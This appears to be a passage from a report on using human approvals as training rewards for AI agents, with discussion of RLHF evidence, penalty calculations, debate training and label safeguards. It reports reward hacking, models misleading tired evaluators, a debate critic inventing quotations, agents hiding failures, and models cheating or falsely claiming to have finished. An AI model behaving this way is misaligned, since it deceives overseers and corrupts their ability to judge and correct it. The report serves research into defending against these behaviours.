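| That work then receives less inspection | Found with an AI judge, not tested on people |
| The effect grows from one version to the next | Conjecture |

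The loop may also weaken by itself where faults show up quickly, because users complain about them and the reward falls. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show more signs of fatigue. A link between the two would not prove that training had caused it, but would be a good reason to stop using those approvals as rewards.

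### A 2024 experiment and its re-examination

For some time, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the main experimental evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about long stories. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs.

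*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later post in ICLR Blogposts, examined the code and found serious problems. The reward model for the story questions received only the question, two possible answers and the model's argument, not the story itself. The model in training received a story cut so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. It could improve its score only by sounding more plausible.

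The reviewers repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Reward hacking still did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

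Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to RLHF with well-informed raters, but it imitates fairly well an overseer who approves work without opening it. The repeat is still discouraging, because the model learned almost nothing about answering correctly from the rewards of a judge that had not seen the story, although it did not become more deceptive.

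ICLR Blogposts covers only one version of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people. The reviewers found less severe cuts in the programming task, which they did not rerun. They also accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish those users from the paid raters in ordinary RLHF. This matters here because a developer can give a paid rater time and instructions, whereas a user who approves an agent's work usually wants to get on with something else.

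### How large a penalty makes honesty pay

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it admits this, it gets a reward of 0. If it hides the failure, it gets 1 when the overseer approves the work and −*P* when the overseer catches it. With a catch rate of *c*, hiding the failure earns on average

(1 − *c*) − *cP*

This is more than 0 unless

*P* > (1 − *c*)/*c*

| Catch rate | Penalty must exceed |
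|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 13.6%, the average for Anthropic's paid testers | 6.4 |
| 5%, their rate after 50 or more prompts | 19 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

In Cursor's simplified example, the penalty for a rejected suggestion is a third of the reward for an accepted one, so a bad suggestion has a negative expected reward only if users reject it more than 75% of the time.

The calculation assumes that training pushes the agent towards the highest average reward, and that the agent hides failures often enough during training to discover how much reward this brings. It also uses the testers' catch rates for clearly dangerous commands as a stand-in for catch rates on concealed failures, which are probably harder to spot.

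Another assumption is that overseers are equally likely to catch every hidden failure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent may learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. If overseers catch 5% of failures on average but only 1% of those in test files, the penalty for hiding a failure in a test file would have to exceed 99.

Developers could reward honesty instead of raising the penalty. If admitting a failure earned 0.5, the penalty needed at a 5% catch rate would drop from 19 to 9. But an agent might collect the 0.5 by giving up on hard tasks, much as Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits.

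Large penalties also weaken the incentive to do sound work when overseers refuse some of it by mistake. With a penalty of 19 and an overseer who wrongly refuses 5% of sound work, an agent that does the task properly earns an average of 0.95 − (0.05 × 19) = 0, no more than one that admits failure. If an overseer refuses sound and faulty work equally often, no penalty can make sound work earn a higher average reward than hiding a failure. Raising the catch rate is therefore much safer than raising the penalty.

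### Rewards from debates

Debate, in which one AI system criticises another's answer in front of a judge, could supply rewards without a person judging every item. The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on the same mathematics problems. One model played both roles, writing a solution as "Alice" and criticising it as "Bob". The weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. The researchers did not use the correct answers to set these rewards, only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the model in a separate run with rewards based on the correct answers.

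| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The gain was only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy began to fall while the reward kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the gain. Debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy.

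The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, which leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to quibble with them because doing so earned more reward.

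This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. The critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the normal judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also cites a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

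Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by having a model write many solutions and selecting the ones a weak judge scored highest. On some coding problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the effect on accuracy. Also selecting the most effective criticisms brought no measurable further gain, but the experiment used 28 questions and could easily have missed a small one.

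A critic helps only if the judge checks what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on coding problems and visual puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. With three of the pairs, judges labelled answers more accurately when they heard a critic than when they heard only the model defending its own answer. The share of wrong answers they endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This drop is more useful for training than the overall gain in accuracy, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

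Debate made no difference with the other two pairs. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. In one pair, the judge did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before using debate to label work. They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so developers may not need longer debates. They tested only the labels and did not train a model on them.

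### Protecting the labels

Developers who still want to learn from people's approvals can take four steps, starting with the cheapest. No one has tested all four together.

The first step is to record whether a person, a standing rule or an automated check approved each piece of work and, if it was a person, whether they opened the work and for how long. An action that ran under a standing rule was not approved by a person and should not count as a success. It is also safe to exclude approvals from people who never opened the work, though opening it doesn't prove that someone read it.

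Excluding uninspected work creates its own risk, as Composer's broken commands show. If only inspected work can lose reward, an agent benefits from producing work that people don't inspect, perhaps because it is long and dull. Developers can prevent this by waiting until the agent has finished its work, then choosing at random which parts an overseer must inspect for training, so that the agent cannot influence the choice.

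The next step is to give each label a weight that reflects how well its source separates good work from bad. Suppose approved work earns 1 and refused work earns 0. If an overseer catches a share *c* of faulty work and wrongly refuses a share *f* of sound work, sound work earns more than faulty work by an average of

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *f*

An overseer who catches 90% of faults (*c*) and refuses 3% of sound work (*f*) has a difference, *c* − *f*, of 0.87. An overseer who catches 5% and refuses 3% has a difference of 0.02, so their labels favour sound work about a fortieth as strongly. Developers could weight labels by *c* − *f* and discard those from any group of overseers for whom it is close to zero. They can estimate *c* from planted errors and *f* from records of refused sound work. Mitchell and colleagues similarly accept approvals in training only if developers audit them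 against independent measures of oversight quality.

Weighting reduces the influence of careless overseers but does not correct a bias they share with careful ones. If overseers approve polished work more readily than plain work, training on the weighted labels will still reward polish.

Developers can also wait to see what happens to the work before rewarding it. Cursor already does this to some extent. According to Daily Dose of DS, its rewards reflect signals such as whether users keep a suggested edit. Developers could also track reverted changes, follow-up fixes and incidents. All of these signals miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and Cursor's Composer model usually gets its feedback within an hour, which leaves little time for faults to surface.

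Waiting longer for outcomes gives better information but makes training harder. If a new version appears every five hours, a fault that emerges after 30 days would come from a model 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues prefer data from the current version, because training on older data is more difficult and makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Late outcomes may therefore be more useful for correcting the weights on labels and for testing new versions than as direct rewards.

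Developers should keep a small set of examples out of training and have experts judge them carefully, with enough time and no stake in the result. If the reward rises while accuracy on this set falls, the model is probably exploiting its judge. With 400 examples and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the set can reveal a large fall but not the two-point difference that debate made. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues assumed that human supervision would be rare but accurate, and that assumption has to be true at least for this set.

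### Work that careful judges also get wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even experts with plenty of time make systematic mistakes in much of the research needed to decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide far less evidence than they seem to, and a reviewer could read every page without noticing the shared mistake.

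Training on human approval could make such errors harder to find. It discourages the mistakes reviewers notice, so a growing share of those that remain are ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of models from earlier in 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch much of this today. The tests show that models sometimes misrepresent failure, but not that training on human approval caused this. The prediction that their errors will become harder to find rests on argument and has no direct experimental support so far.

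If the argument is right, the four steps help much less with this kind of work. An overseer can inspect it thoroughly and still approve an error. Planted errors include only faults that someone already knows how to recognise, so a catch rate measured with them would be too high, and the carefully judged examples could contain the same mistakes as the rest. People correct many errors in ordinary software after seeing the results, but they might discover that a safety assessment was over-optimistic only after the system had done serious harm.

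Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives to training directly on approval. The first is to train a model on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on what it learns carrying over to the harder task. To confirm that the learning had carried over, developers would need either a reliable theory of how it transfers or some way to judge the harder task. The second is to divide the work into parts that are easier to judge, as debate tries to do. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. The experiments with debate offer little guidance on this because they used mathematics, code and puzzles with known answers.

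Researchers could test both options on tasks that only experts can judge, or on finished research whose results a model has not seen. Both tests require someone to know the right answer, so good results might not carry over to questions that no expert can yet settle.
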